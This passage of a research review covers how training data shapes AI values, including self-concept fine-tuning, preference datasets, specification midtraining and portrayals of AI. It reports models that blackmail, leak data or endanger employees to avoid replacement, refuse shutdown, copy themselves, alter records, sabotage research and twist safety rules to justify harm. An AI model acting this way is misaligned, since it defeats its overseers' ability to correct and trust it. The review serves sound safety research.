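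Success on these scenarios also does not guarantee good conduct elsewhere. Sonnet 4.5 hardly ever chose blackmail, but in situations far from its training data it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 did. A later post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes four other failures in simulated deployments, in which AI agents altered records, hid a code change, mislabelled a transcript and coached a person acting as a proxy. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that later Claude models, which had perfect scores on the blackmail scenarios, had taken unauthorised actions in cybersecurity tests.

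All the results on advice data come from one laboratory's models, constitution and tests. Kutasov and colleagues worked mainly with Anthropic's small and medium-sized models and warn that other laboratories may get different results. The most useful check would be for an outside team to train copies of an open model on advice with and without the final rewrite, then test them on scenarios that the people writing the advice had never seen.

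### Conversations about what "I" means

The advice conversations are full of judgements about what people should do. In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) removed such judgements and tested whether plain statements about a model's identity would still change its choices. A language model could take "I" to mean its parameters, the process now running, its whole family of models, its goal, or its preferences. If "I" means the goal, it would survive the deletion of the parameters as long as another system pursued that goal.

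Hao and Ho wrote 100 questions about what the model is, what else would count as the same self, which changes it would survive and when it would end. Claude Opus 5 paraphrased each question 11 times, bringing the total to 1,200. Claude Opus 4.6 answered every question once for each of the five self-conceptions, producing 6,000 short dialogues. Opus 5 checked that no dialogue stated or implied a preference, an intention or a value judgement, or made a claim about consciousness. The researchers fine-tuned five open models separately on each self-conception, producing 25 models.

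In the main test, a maintainer proposed to end one of the five things and keep the others, with no effect on the quality of the work. Each trained model became more likely to refuse when the proposal would end whatever it had learned to call "I". A second test proposed to shut the model down and hand its work either to an identical copy or to an unrelated system:

| What "I" refers to | Rise in refusals to end it (percentage points) | Approved shutdown, identical copy takes over | Approved shutdown, unrelated system takes over |
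|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 45 | 74% | 18% |
| Running process | 52 | 11% | 5% |
| Model family | 27 | 74% | 28% |
| Goal | 8 | 95% | 52% |
| Preferences | 24 | 84% | 13% |
| No added training | – | 47% | 58% |

Of the 20 changes in refusal rates for things a model had not learned to call "I", 14 were decreases, so the models did not simply become more protective of everything. A model that identified with its parameters usually accepted shutdown if the same parameters survived elsewhere, while one that identified with the running process refused either way, because the process would still end.

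Some self-conceptions also made models more likely to favour copying themselves. Models that identified with their parameters, family, goal or preferences approved an unnecessary copy of themselves in 42 to 53 per cent of responses, compared with 15 per cent for untrained models. When models could configure a successor, the untrained ones almost always chose one that would follow its operator, while those that identified with their family, goal or preferences made it their own continuation in 43 to 48 per cent of responses.

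The filter removed stated preferences, but each model's dialogues still described when "you end". Pretraining text includes many people, and fictional machines, who try to avoid their own end. Earlier training may have given the models a wish to preserve the self, and fine-tuning may have added a new fact about that self. If so, a developer who writes conversations explaining what a model is can't assume that neutral wording will leave the model's preferences unchanged.

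The models answered multiple-choice questions and had no tools or opportunity to copy anything. Hao and Ho used one random seed and low-rank fine-tuning. Subliminal learning seems to depend on that method, so full fine-tuning may have different effects. One baseline is also uncertain because, before training, gpt-oss-120b usually declined to answer questions about replacing its parameters and reached a decision in only 9 of 64 responses. Still, in 72 of the 75 comparisons, the trained model differed from its baseline in the predicted direction, which would be unlikely if the effect came from one unusual model.

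### Conversations with real people

A language model wrote almost everything in the datasets described so far. PRISM, by contrast, is a public dataset of what people chose to ask and which answers they liked (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*). In late 2023, the researchers used Prolific, a website for paid research participants, to recruit 1,500 people born in 75 countries. They matched samples of about 300 people in Britain and 300 in the United States to census figures for age, sex and ethnicity, and ran 33 smaller studies in other countries. Participants spent about 70 minutes on the study and earned £9 an hour.

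Participants first described their values and wrote a few sentences instructing an AI system how to behave. The researchers then asked each participant to have six conversations with AI models: two on any topic, two on something that mattered to them, and two on something controversial where they lived. Up to four models answered the opening message, and participants rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The highest-rated model continued the conversation. The study collected 8,011 conversations with 21 models and 68,371 ratings, each linked to a profile of the person who gave it.

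Preferences differed even among people who asked the same question, such as "Does God exist?", which came from seven religious and seven irreligious participants. No model suited everyone. A participant shown the American sample's overall favourite beside three random alternatives would choose it only 45 per cent of the time. When Kirk and colleagues let 100 American men choose a model for everybody, the wider sample tended to like it less than the model chosen by a representative group of 100 Americans. The dataset is itself biased, since all the participants spoke English and they were disproportionately white, Western and educated.

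Two years later, 530 of the same people returned to judge models trained on these ratings. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, compared four versions of Llama, a family of open models from Meta. One was unchanged and another received a written description of the user. A third learned from everyone's ratings together. The fourth also learned a short numerical code for each participant, by minimising

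α × (loss with the participant's own code) + (1 − α) × (loss with a shared code)

where α sets how much weight individual taste gets. Participants talked to all four without knowing which was which.

Participants preferred both models trained on the ratings to the other two. But the model with individual codes did only slightly better than the one trained on pooled ratings, so most of the benefit came from what participants had in common.

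That shared taste was partly unhealthy. Training on the ratings made the models wordier, more sycophantic and more inclined to seek a relationship with the user. People reward these traits in a short trial, but Kirk and colleagues warn that the traits could do harm over time. This matters for teaching values through human conversations, because a rating records what someone liked for a few minutes and may be a poor guide to what they would endorse on reflection. Simulating the participants would not solve the problem. Given their profiles, GPT-4o ranked the four models in roughly the right order, but it predicted individual judgements poorly and brought up different topics from the ones the participants chose.

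### Choices between answers that are too alike

People can express a value in a preference dataset only if one of the answers they choose from reflects it. Someone who tells a chatbot about a bereavement might want comfort that draws on their faith. If all four answers are secular, their choice will record something else, such as a preference for short answers. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) found in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* that this happens often.

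Researchers surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person read everyday requests and chose between answers that leaned towards secular or traditional values, or towards self-expression or material security. People's choices varied widely within every country. When 21 leading models answered the same requests in English, nearly all leaned towards secular values and self-expression, and their answers covered only 41 per cent of the range of human scores. On average, a set of four answers sampled from one model in the usual way included a traditional one 15 per cent of the time.

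Zhang and colleagues got more varied answers by asking one model to write a set of four answers representing diverse values. Traditional answers appeared in 60 per cent of these sets. They call this method negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely.

In one experiment, GPT-4o was given PRISM's opening messages and chose whichever candidate answer best fitted a given value. When the candidates were PRISM's original answers from 21 models, fine-tuning on these choices hardly moved a model towards that value, and a judge preferred its answers to the untrained model's about half the time. When the candidates were varied answers from a single model, the judge preferred the fine-tuned model's answers 70 to 90 per cent of the time. GPT-4o made all the choices and also scored the results, so the experiment measures what the candidate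 answers allow a model to learn, not the effect of real people's ratings. It may help to explain why individual codes added so little in *PRISM-X*. If the answers people rated differed mainly in style, their ratings could carry little information about their deeper disagreements.

Zhang and colleagues then used the method to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. Participants earned $28 to $90 an hour, depending on country and education. Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, compared with 1 per cent in PRISM, and the typical participant had 26 conversations, compared with six in PRISM. People explained their choice in writing for 44 per cent of the comparisons. At least ten people compared the same answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so developers can see disagreement directly instead of inferring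 it. The dataset makes it easier to teach a model different values, but developers still have to decide which of them a model should express by default.

### What one-sided training removes

A developer might train a model towards one set of values and rely on users who want another to ask for it. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) show in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* that this can fail. They used questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers that reflect opposite cultural values, such as individual choice and loyalty to the group. They trained copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 towards one side and tracked what happened to the other.

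Their analysis of reinforcement learning explains why one side takes over. The usual method rewards preferred answers and penalises the model for moving away from its starting point. The best solution gives an answer y to a prompt x the probability

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) × exp(β r(x, y))

where π₀ is the starting model, r is the reward and β grows as the penalty weakens. If answers on one side earn 0.1 more reward than answers on the other, their odds are multiplied by exp(0.1β). Starting from even odds, that gives about 2.7 to 1 when β is 10 and about 148 to 1 when β is 50. A slight majority among the people who rated the answers can therefore become near-unanimity in the model.

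In the experiments, the models soon favoured the trained side in most of their ordinary answers, including those about work and family, which the training questions had left out. One-sided training is meant to do this, but it also made the models worse at following explicit instructions to answer from the opposing side. This decline appeared with supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. It came later in free writing, and some models that no longer picked the opposing option could still argue for it in their own words.

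Refusal explained only a small part of this. In most failures, the model could no longer tell which of two answers expressed the view it had been asked for. Dierking and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1 briefly on questions that asked only which answer matched which view. Its ability to recognise the views and to follow them both rose from near zero to over 90 per cent, while its ordinary answers still mostly favoured the side it had been trained towards. The prompts for the two tasks had similar wording, so part of the recovery may come from practice on a closely related task.

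Commercial models train on many values at once, so the loss is probably less severe in practice. The experiments are still relevant to the advice conversations, because step 6 pushes every response towards one constitution. Kutasov and colleagues tested whether their models behaved badly. Testing whether the models could still explain a moral view that the constitution disfavours, to a user who wanted to understand it, would show whether the rewriting causes a similar loss.

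Dierking and colleagues also propose a way to keep several views in a model's ordinary answers. The developer chooses a target mix of views, and training adds a penalty when the model's mix departs from it. In theory, the resulting share of each view is proportional to

(share under ordinary training)^(1−α) × (target share)^α

with α between 0 and 1. If ordinary training would produce a 99 to 1 split and the target is an even one, setting α to 0.5 gives about 91 to 9. In two small trials, training with this penalty raised the reward on one cultural dimension while bringing another closer to its target. How developers should choose the target is a question that Dierking and colleagues leave to future work.

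## Documents that explain a model's intended values

The advice conversations that Kutasov and colleagues tested worked much better after Claude had rewritten them to fit Anthropic's constitution. The constitution is a model specification, a developer's account of how its model should behave and why. A developer can also train a model directly on text about such a specification.

Specifications differ in style. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the Model Spec as a formal framework for model behaviour. *Thoughts on Claude’s Constitution* (2026), a personal essay by a member of OpenAI's alignment team, describes the Model Spec as a collection of principles and rules, each with its own level of authority. According to the essay, Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) differs in character because it is an attempt to set out what "constitutes" Claude. Anthropic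 lets anyone use the constitution's text for any purpose, so outside researchers can experiment with it.

### Reading first, then practising

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, developed a method with four steps:

1. The developer writes a specification.
2. A language model generates a large and varied set of documents that discuss it, such as internal memos, research reports, blog posts and case studies.
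3. The model in training learns to predict the text of these documents, just as it did in pretraining.
4. The developer fine-tunes the model on conversations in which an assistant behaves as the specification asks.

The method is a form of synthetic document training, because the documents resemble ordinary pretraining text. It is meant to address the problem that several sets of values can fit the same demonstrations. Li and colleagues hoped that a model that already knew the reasons for a behaviour would learn the intended values from examples of it.

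### The cheese experiment

The first test used preferences about cheese. The fine-tuning data consisted of chats in which the assistant said, for example, that it preferred cream cheese to Brie. Someone who likes affordable things might have these preferences, but so might someone who likes American things, or someone who just likes those cheeses.

Li and colleagues wrote two specifications, one attributing the preferences to affordability and the other to pro-American values. They trained two copies of Llama 3.1-8B, a pretrained model from Meta, each on documents about a different specification. They then trained both copies on the same cheese chats.

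The copies then expressed different values on subjects the cheese chats didn't cover. The first preferred more affordable art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Models trained on the documents but not on the cheese chats showed the same values more weakly.

A simplified Bayesian calculation suggests why the chats would help even though they are equally consistent with affordability and patriotism. Suppose reading about affordability leaves a model with the expectations in the second column below, and the model then sees ten cheese choices. The numbers are invented.

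| What the assistant might value | Probability after the documents | Probability it gives each cheese choice | Probability after ten choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affordable things | 30% | 0.9 | 75% |
| American things | 1% | 0.9 | 2% |
| Only those cheeses | 9% | 0.9 | 22% |
| None of these | 60% | 0.5 | under 1% |

The choices rule out the hypothesis that the assistant has no such preferences, and most of that hypothesis's probability moves to affordability, the explanation that the documents made likely. Affordability stays thirty times as probable as patriotism throughout.

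The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*, a news article on the study, reports that the documents had to explicitly present the behaviour as a consequence of the value. It wasn't enough for both to appear in the same training data.

This comes close to testing the argument about ambiguous examples, since the demonstrations were identical and only the explanations differed. The effect also held on average over four training runs. But the researchers measured which items and opinions the models favoured, and a model gives up nothing by preferring cheap furniture. They needed a harder test to find out whether explanations change what a model does when it has something to lose.

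### Results on agentic misalignment

For that, they used an agentic misalignment evaluation, a set of workplace simulations like the blackmail test. In this version, the model could leak confidential information or endanger an employee to avoid being replaced.

The specification for this experiment dealt with self-preservation. It explained how fear of being shut down can distort judgement, and why a model that knows little about its situation shouldn't assume that good ends will justify its means. It also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence to encourage the model to accept that parts of its existence won't last. The fine-tuning data contained only short chats with a single reply and no tools.

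Li and colleagues compared their method with fine-tuning on replies that included reasoning traces, which is the supervised part of deliberative alignment. These are the average rates of harmful behaviour:

| Model | Before training | Fine-tuning with reasoning traces | Specification documents, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

Neither the documents nor the fine-tuning alone came close to these results. The advantage over fine-tuning with traces was large for Qwen2.5-32B but much smaller for Qwen3-32B. For both models, documents followed by fine-tuning without traces also beat fine-tuning with traces. Developers could therefore teach values without training on polished traces, which puts monitoring at risk.

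The documents also reduced the number of example conversations the models needed. Li and colleagues kept the documents at 41 million tokens and varied the fine-tuning set from 1,250 to 80,000 examples. With the documents, Qwen2.5-32B needed about a fortieth as many examples to reach a comparable result. Qwen3-32B needed about a sixtieth as many without traces and a tenth as many with them. These comparisons don't include the work and compute needed to write the documents and train on them.

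With enough fine-tuning data, however, the two methods produced similar results on Qwen3-32B. Fine-tuning with traces alone brought the rate close to zero, so the documents could lower it very little further. A harder test might still show a difference, but Li and colleagues accept that their method might not add much to post-training that uses a lot of reasoning data. They ran this experiment only once for each setting.

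Like the advice data, the specification covered the theme of the test, in this case self-preservation. *Model Spec Midtraining* is therefore better evidence that a model can apply guidance in a new setting than that guidance on one subject improves behaviour on another.

The order of training also differed between the two experiments. In a discussion of *Model Spec Midtraining* on the forum LessWrong, one of the researchers explained that they normally apply the method before a model has any chat training, as they did with the cheese models. In the agentic tests, the researchers applied it to finished chat models to find out whether it would help models like those in use.

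A reader in the same discussion worried that, with this order, a model that already has a sense of itself might read the documents as a description of what its developers want to see, and play along. The researcher replied that a capable model might work this out later even if it read the documents early, and that more realistic and varied documents should help. Another reader gathered that all the training used LoRA and asked whether full fine-tuning would give the same results, which it didn't for subliminal learning.

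### Rules, reasons and more rules

Developers disagree about how to write a specification. Some expect a model that understands the purpose of a rule to work out what to do in cases the rule doesn't cover. Others think values are too vague to restrain a model in unfamiliar situations, and prefer to write explicit rules for more of those situations.

Li and colleagues compared three specifications built on the same five rules. The first gave only the rules, the second added the reasons behind each rule, and the third instead added detailed subrules until it was as long as the second. They trained Qwen models on the same number of tokens for each specification.

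Reasons and subrules both reduced harmful behaviour compared with the bare rules. The clearest difference between them was in what the researchers call policy misuse, where a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify doing harm. According to The Decoder, a model might describe its own deletion as an irreversible action of the kind that a rule forbids. These are the rates of policy misuse:

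| Specification | Qwen2.5 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Five rules | 20% | 6% |
| Five rules with subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Five rules with reasons | 2% | 0% |

Explaining the reasons for rules reduced policy misuse more than adding subrules did, clearly for Qwen2.5 but by only two points for Qwen3. But policy misuse is only one kind of bad reasoning, and explaining a rule's purpose directly addresses it. A model given more subrules might do better in a field such as medical confidentiality, where many right answers depend on details that can't be derived from a general purpose.

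The bare rules were also at a disadvantage because they were shorter, so documents about them had to contain less information or more repetition to fill the same number of tokens. Some of the benefit of both longer specifications may come from having more content to teach. The Decoder's report mentions that reasons worked better than a plain list of rules but omits that a longer list did too. It also reports that concrete guidance worked better than a general instruction to behave like an ethical human, which favours detail. A developer could include both reasons and subrules, but the experiment didn't test that combination.

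### Anthropic's constitution documents

Kutasov and colleagues used a similar method on Anthropic's own models, but with the full constitution instead of a specification written for one test. Claude first lists about a hundred types of document, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, and splits them into several thousand subtypes, such as a French podcast known for its scepticism about progress in AI. Claude is then given the constitution and drafts several documents of each subtype. A fresh copy of Claude looks for faults in each draft and rewrites it, and a final step scores the results and discards the weak ones.

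The instructions call for documents with a range of opinions, including some that criticise the constitution. The documents must not contain invented experts, dates or events, because a model trained on such details could come to believe them. Any quotes from Claude must fit the constitution, so that training doesn't teach the model that Claude misbehaves.

The researchers tried several kinds of document. Some stated that Claude behaves as the constitution describes, and others claimed that an AI system that follows one part of it also follows the rest. The most effective kinds either imitated ordinary web text or discussed the constitution freely, as a student might in a report on her country's constitution. Kutasov and colleagues think open discussion lets the model explore the details without treating them as orders.

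Training on a set of documents with more than 300 million tokens, including some fiction, lowered the rate of blackmail from over 60 per cent to 25 per cent. The rate kept falling as the set grew to 350 million tokens. A large set with more emphasis on stories about well-behaved AI systems lowered it from 65 to 19 per cent. These models had little other safety training and were tested only for blackmail, so the rates aren't comparable with the 22 per cent average for Claude Sonnet 4 in the advice experiments.

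Documents and stories together produced the fall from 65 to 19 per cent, compared with a model that had neither. In a separate comparison, adding about 12,000 stories to the other documents reduced blackmail and similar misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3.

### Documents compared with chats

Kutasov and colleagues compared training on documents with training on conversations that contained the same information about Claude. For every document in each set, they had Claude write a question that the document could answer. The assistant's reply was a lightly rephrased version of the document. They then trained separate models on the documents and on the conversations.

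Models trained on any of the document types recalled the constitution more accurately and invented less about it. They did only slightly better on open questions about values, which depend more on how a model behaves in conversation.

The researchers suggest that a model learns to pick up facts from documents during pretraining, whereas chats mostly teach it how to use what it knows. A chat in which the assistant states an unfamiliar fact about itself could therefore teach the model either that the fact is true or that the assistant makes things up when asked about this subject. Models made things up more often after chat training, which fits this account, but Kutasov and colleagues say that they don't fully understand the difference. One way to check would be to ask the chat-trained models about other subjects they know little about, where a learned habit of making things up might also appear.

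Researchers at Google DeepMind found a similar division when they adapted both methods to Gemini 3 Flash. They used a short list of good traits to generate documents, such as Reddit threads and emails, about a world in which Gemini has those traits, along with chats in which the assistant displays them. The documents were much better than chats alone at teaching the model to name the traits when asked about important values.

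The chats improved behaviour more reliably than the documents did. They improved results on all four safety tests, which included playing therapist to a deluded client and resisting an auditor that adapted its pressure over five turns. The documents improved results on most of the tests, often adding to the benefit of the chats.

The team got no benefit from documents for many weeks, and its early attempts often damaged the model's abilities. Starting from a pretrained model seemed to help, because a finished chat model could forget how to use tools and then pass a safety test by failing to do anything. Results also improved after the team began planning, for each document, which trait it would show, what Gemini would do because of that trait, and how the reader would learn why. The team didn't test these changes separately.

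Repetition caused other problems. In many early documents, a character criticised something Gemini did and then realised that Gemini had been right, which may have taught the model the criticism along with the praise. The team also once included so many chat examples of asking users to clarify vague requests that the model asked for clarification of "What is 1+1?". Each example was reasonable, but the model learned to ask for clarification everywhere. The team suspects that a bare list of traits encourages such overuse, and its best results came from a document that also explained how to weigh traits against each other and when not to act on them.

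### Persistence through later training

Developers usually follow training on these documents with reinforcement learning, which could undo their effect. Kutasov and colleagues prepared four versions of a small Claude model. One had only generic fine-tuning, and another was first trained on the constitution documents. The other two were trained on the documents and then on careful chats, about avoiding harm for one version and about the model's own values for the other. All four then went through reinforcement learning on tasks designed to make them less harmful.

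The versions trained on the documents did better from the start on questions about the constitution, the agentic tests and an automated audit, and they stayed ahead. The researchers conclude that the documents and the reinforcement learning complemented each other. However, reinforcement learning improved the models' recall of the constitution but not their answers to open questions about values, which doesn't fit this conclusion neatly.

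The rewards in this reinforcement learning favoured the same kind of conduct as the documents, so the result doesn't show what would happen if a model were rewarded for passing tests by any available means. Kutasov and colleagues don't expect the documents to stop a model from learning to cheat in that situation. Li and colleagues didn't test their method against reinforcement learning.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* found that, after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, a model that had read 340 million tokens about well-behaved AI systems did no better on realistic tests than one that had read about badly behaved ones. The documents described fictional incidents. They didn't explain a specification, an approach OpenAI lists among those still to try. This result could differ from those of other studies because of the documents or because of the reinforcement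 learning that followed.

The effects of these documents may also last better if the model reads them earlier. For *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) inserted short comments based on a constitution into about a tenth of their pretraining documents. The comments average 53 tokens and respond in the first person to the text before them, citing the relevant articles of the constitution. The annotated text was half harmful and half harmless. They trained models with 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens, either spreading the comments throughout pretraining or saving them for midtraining.

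Both versions learned from the same text and differed only in when they saw the comments. On new dilemmas about AI risk, the model that saw the comments from the start did 19 percentage points better than the one that saw them late. The late version did no better than a model trained without the comments. With a smaller model and a fifth of the data, the gap was only about 4 points. Adding the comments late worked just as well for helping the model resist attempts to talk it into harmful answers.

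After training on 60,000 unrelated chemistry examples, all the models followed the constitution less well, but those that had seen the comments from the start kept part of their advantage over the others. Mixing in 3,000 of the original safety examples largely restored every model's results.

This is compatible with Li and colleagues' success with midtraining. Their documents explained a specification at length, whereas Minder and colleagues added brief reactions to web pages and used models about a tenth of the size. Minder and colleagues also measured values from the probabilities that models gave to fixed answers, and ran each version with a single random seed.

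Their results are relevant to the proposal by Aydin and colleagues, some of whom also worked on this study, to train a model on first-person experience. In smaller models, third-person comments had hardly any effect on how well a model followed the constitution. Yet Anthropic tells Claude to write its constitution documents as a third party, and those documents worked. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to settle whether first-person or third-person writing is better.

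### Understanding or a richer description

Li and colleagues say informally that they want a model to do the right thing for the right reasons. Their results could mean either that a model has come to understand its principles and acts on them, or that it has learned a fuller description of a character called Claude or Llama and imitates that character more accurately.

Both accounts predict success in new situations. A novelist doesn't need to be thrifty to work out which coat a thrifty character would buy. Similarly, a model that has read that Llama values affordability could predict Llama's taste in art without sharing that value. The cheese models also adopted whichever explanation they were given. They evidently learned the reason as a fact about the assistant, and nothing suggests that they judged whether it was a good one.

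The same doubt applies to the models' reasoning in the agentic tests. According to The Decoder, before the training the models excused harmful acts by appealing to urgency or self-preservation. Afterwards they wrote about accepting impermanence and noticing their own bias towards survival. These are the themes of the specification, so the new reasoning might have helped cause the better behaviour, or the models might only have learned to write this way too.

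Kutasov and colleagues offer better evidence that their models did more than memorise. Models that recalled the constitution more accurately also gave better answers to open questions and blackmailed less often. But the models were trained on different amounts of material, and more training could have improved recall and behaviour separately. The team at Google DeepMind found that its early models could name the traits before they reliably showed them in conversation, so a model can learn what a specification says without acting on it.

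The strongest evidence for imitation is that the values seem to depend on which identity the model adopts. After training on the constitution documents, Anthropic's models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks and when asked what "you" think. Training on chats carefully written to fit the constitution didn't remove this difference, and Claude Opus 4.5 still showed it. Kutasov and colleagues take this to mean that the model hasn't fully identified with Claude. In one of their sabotage tests, Claude Sonnet 4 also behaved much worse when the scenario gave the AI system a different name.

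Minder and colleagues found a similar dependence. The early comments improved their model's choices in dilemmas about AI risk only when the assistant in the fine-tuning data spoke in the same voice as the comments. When the data used ordinary assistant replies, the improvement mostly stayed tied to a way of writing that the model didn't connect with the assistant. When the model did make the connection, the assistant also picked up things that the fine-tuning hadn't taught. After the researchers removed every fine-tuning example that cited certain articles of the constitution, the model still cited those articles about a fifth as often as usual, while a model trained without the early comments never cited them.

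In most practical situations, a model that imitated its intended values without fail would be as useful as one that understood them. The difference matters when a prompt puts the model in another role, or when following the wording of a rule would defeat its purpose. For example, a rule against deleting records might exist to protect patients, but a hospital might ask the model to erase a file that exposes one patient's address to a violent relative. A model that understood the rule's purpose should at least identify the conflict, even if it leaves the decision to the staff.

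The comparison of specifications could also include one whose reasons are well written but don't support its rules. If a model trained on it behaved as well as one trained on sound reasons, the benefit would come from the length or tone of the explanations, not their logic. Repeating the test with the model under an unfamiliar name would show whether the reasons still guided its behaviour when it had no described character to imitate.

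## Portrayals of AI systems, and whether early effects last

Language models are pretrained on many descriptions of other AI systems before they are trained on their developer's description of how they should behave. The pretraining text includes film summaries in which HAL 9000 murders a crew, newspaper columns about killer robots, and research papers on how a model might deceive the people training it. If a developer then tells a model that it is an AI assistant, it may predict that it will act like the AI systems in those texts. Tice and colleagues call this self-fulfilling misalignment, a term they take from the alignment researcher Alex Turner. If this hypothesis is correct, even sincere warnings about dangerous AI could make the models trained on them slightly more dangerous.

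The hypothesis also suggests adding accounts of AI systems behaving well as a remedy. Such accounts seem to be scarce. Of the 529 documents that Tice and colleagues labelled by hand, 230 showed AI systems or other non-human minds in conflict with people, and few showed AI systems behaving well. But the researchers had looked mainly in science fiction and AI safety writing, so we can't infer the proportions on the web as a whole from this sample.

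### Changing what a model reads about AI

To test the hypothesis, Tice and colleagues trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters each, on 500 billion tokens of web text followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. Each model cost about $35,000. They trained one model on ordinary data and another on data from which a blocklist had removed most text about AI. For the other two, they added synthetic documents to the ordinary data, which made up about 1 per cent of the tokens. One model's documents showed AI systems behaving badly, and the other's showed them behaving well.

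The documents took the form of news articles, research papers, lectures, textbook chapters and film plots. Each showed an AI system facing a dilemma from the team's two-option test, choosing one of the options, and explaining why it had avoided the other. The team wrote about 2,800 documents of each kind for every one of 2,671 questions. It wrote none for a further 1,503 questions, which it had based on a textbook. These are the rates at which the models chose the misaligned option before any post-training:

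| Training data | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI text removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad portrayals added | 51% | 40% |
| Good portrayals added | 9% | 6% |

The good portrayals had by far the largest effect, and it carried over to questions that no document had covered. Those questions still had the same format, and the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, had written them about similar risks. The four models hardly differed on a test of general personality traits such as openness and agreeableness, which suggests the effect was fairly narrow.

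The evidence that ordinary text about AI does harm is weaker. The ordinary model chose the misaligned option 45 per cent of the time, which is close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. It also had the strongest tendency to choose whichever option came first. A model that always did this would score exactly 50 per cent, because the researchers put each option first equally often. The ordinary model's score may therefore reflect difficulty understanding the questions more than an expectation that AI systems behave badly.

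The blocklist was also broad. It removed any document that mentioned OpenAI or "large language models", and any that combined a word like "robot" with one like "kills". For example, it removed a news report about a public meeting on the ethics of military AI. The filtered model was therefore trained without most discussion of AI, including neutral and favourable discussion, so its better score can't be credited to the absence of bad portrayals alone.

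### Early and late additions

Tice and colleagues also tried adding the documents only in midtraining, or only in a short extra stage after it. Each late addition used about 500 million tokens of synthetic text, compared with 5.5 billion when the documents ran throughout. All the models then had the same post-training, with 2.15 million example conversations and about 270,000 preference pairs. The table shows how often the models made misaligned choices after post-training, on the questions with matching documents and without a system prompt (an opening instruction from the developer).

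| Portrayals | When added | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 44.7% | 34.9% |
| Good | Throughout | 9.2% | 13.2% |
| Good | Midtraining only | 6.0% | 24.2% |
| Good | After midtraining | 0.9% | 15.2% |
| Bad | Throughout | 50.8% | 26.9% |
| Bad | Midtraining only | 67.2% | 44.6% |
| Bad | After midtraining | 73.5% | 45.7% |

Before post-training, documents portraying AI systems changed the model more the later it read them. After post-training, the model that had read good portrayals throughout did best, and the one that had read them only in midtraining had lost much of its advantage. Tice and colleagues conclude that midtraining alone gives most of the benefit, but after post-training this depends on the system prompt. Midtraining alone gave about half the benefit of reading good portrayals throughout when there was no system prompt, and about four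 fifths with an instruction in the system prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless.

All three models with good portrayals got worse during post-training. Tice and colleagues blame the safety examples' narrow focus on misuse.

The most surprising result was that the model trained on bad portrayals throughout ended below the model trained on ordinary data. To explain this, Tice and colleagues cite *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025). As they describe that work, a model exposed to undesirable behaviour early in training learns to represent it clearly, which makes the behaviour easier to target in post-training. But the models exposed to bad portrayals only late in training ended above the ordinary one, so the explanation would have to apply only to early exposure. The model trained on bad portrayals throughout had also begun to improve near the start of midtraining, well before post-training,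 while the rate of bad portrayals in its data stayed the same. The researchers can't explain this, and they trained each model only once, so chance may have played a part.

The models trained on good portrayals scored slightly lower on tests of ability. The average score on seven tests was 49 per cent for the ordinary model, 45 for the model with good portrayals throughout training and 47 for the two that had them added late. With good portrayals throughout, scores for factual knowledge and following instructions stayed fairly close to the ordinary model's, but the score for everyday physical reasoning fell from 66 to 55. Without repeated runs, nobody can say how much of this was chance either.

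On the same questions and without a system prompt, another developer's 7-billion-parameter model, Olmo 3, chose the misaligned option 15.2 per cent of the time. This was close to the best of these models, although nobody had added these portrayals to Olmo 3's data. It had trained on over ten times as much text. Good portrayals might still improve a stronger model like Olmo 3, or they might only provide what longer and better training already does.

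### Stories about good AI systems

Tice and colleagues tried two sets of fiction in midtraining, and neither lowered the rate of misaligned choices nearly as much as the scenario documents did. One set contained 5,219 rewritten texts from public-domain fiction (881 million tokens), including a *Huckleberry Finn* in which Huck has a cheerful, steadfast AI companion. The other contained 28,872 new stories about a virtuous entity with an invented name (346 million tokens). Much of their text was scenery and plot, and the stories rarely resembled the test. The team also suspects that models of this size can't generalise from stories about a kind companion to a decision about deceiving their developers.

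Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic had more success with stories. They think that a model in an unfamiliar situation treats the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continues it like science fiction. Their evidence includes the sabotage test, set in cancer research, in which Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse when it was given a name other than Claude. They infer that under another name the model drops the character it learned in safety training.

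This result doesn't show where the underlying behaviour came from. A model might also sabotage research because the scenario gives it a goal and an obvious way to achieve it, regardless of which novels were in its training data.

For a more direct test, the team changed the stories by having a pretrained model write fiction about AI systems that act in line with Anthropic's constitution. The stories did not mention blackmail or the other temptations in the simulated workplace tests. The team trained a base model on 14 million tokens of these stories and then on ordinary chats. This model misbehaved significantly less in the tests than one given only the chats.

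A second set of about 12,000 stories, or 30 million tokens, portrayed psychological health. The AI characters set boundaries, handled self-criticism and stayed calm in difficult conversations, many of them ordinary. The narration described the characters' feelings and the reasons for their choices, which a transcript of their actions would leave out. Adding these stories to the team's constitution documents further reduced misconduct. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether the psychological theme was necessary, and accept that any stories about kind and ethical AI systems might have worked.

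Neither experiment included a control set of stories about something other than AI. Training a model on the same amount of fiction about kind people would show whether the AI characters mattered or whether stories about good conduct help in general.

### OpenAI's test on a larger model

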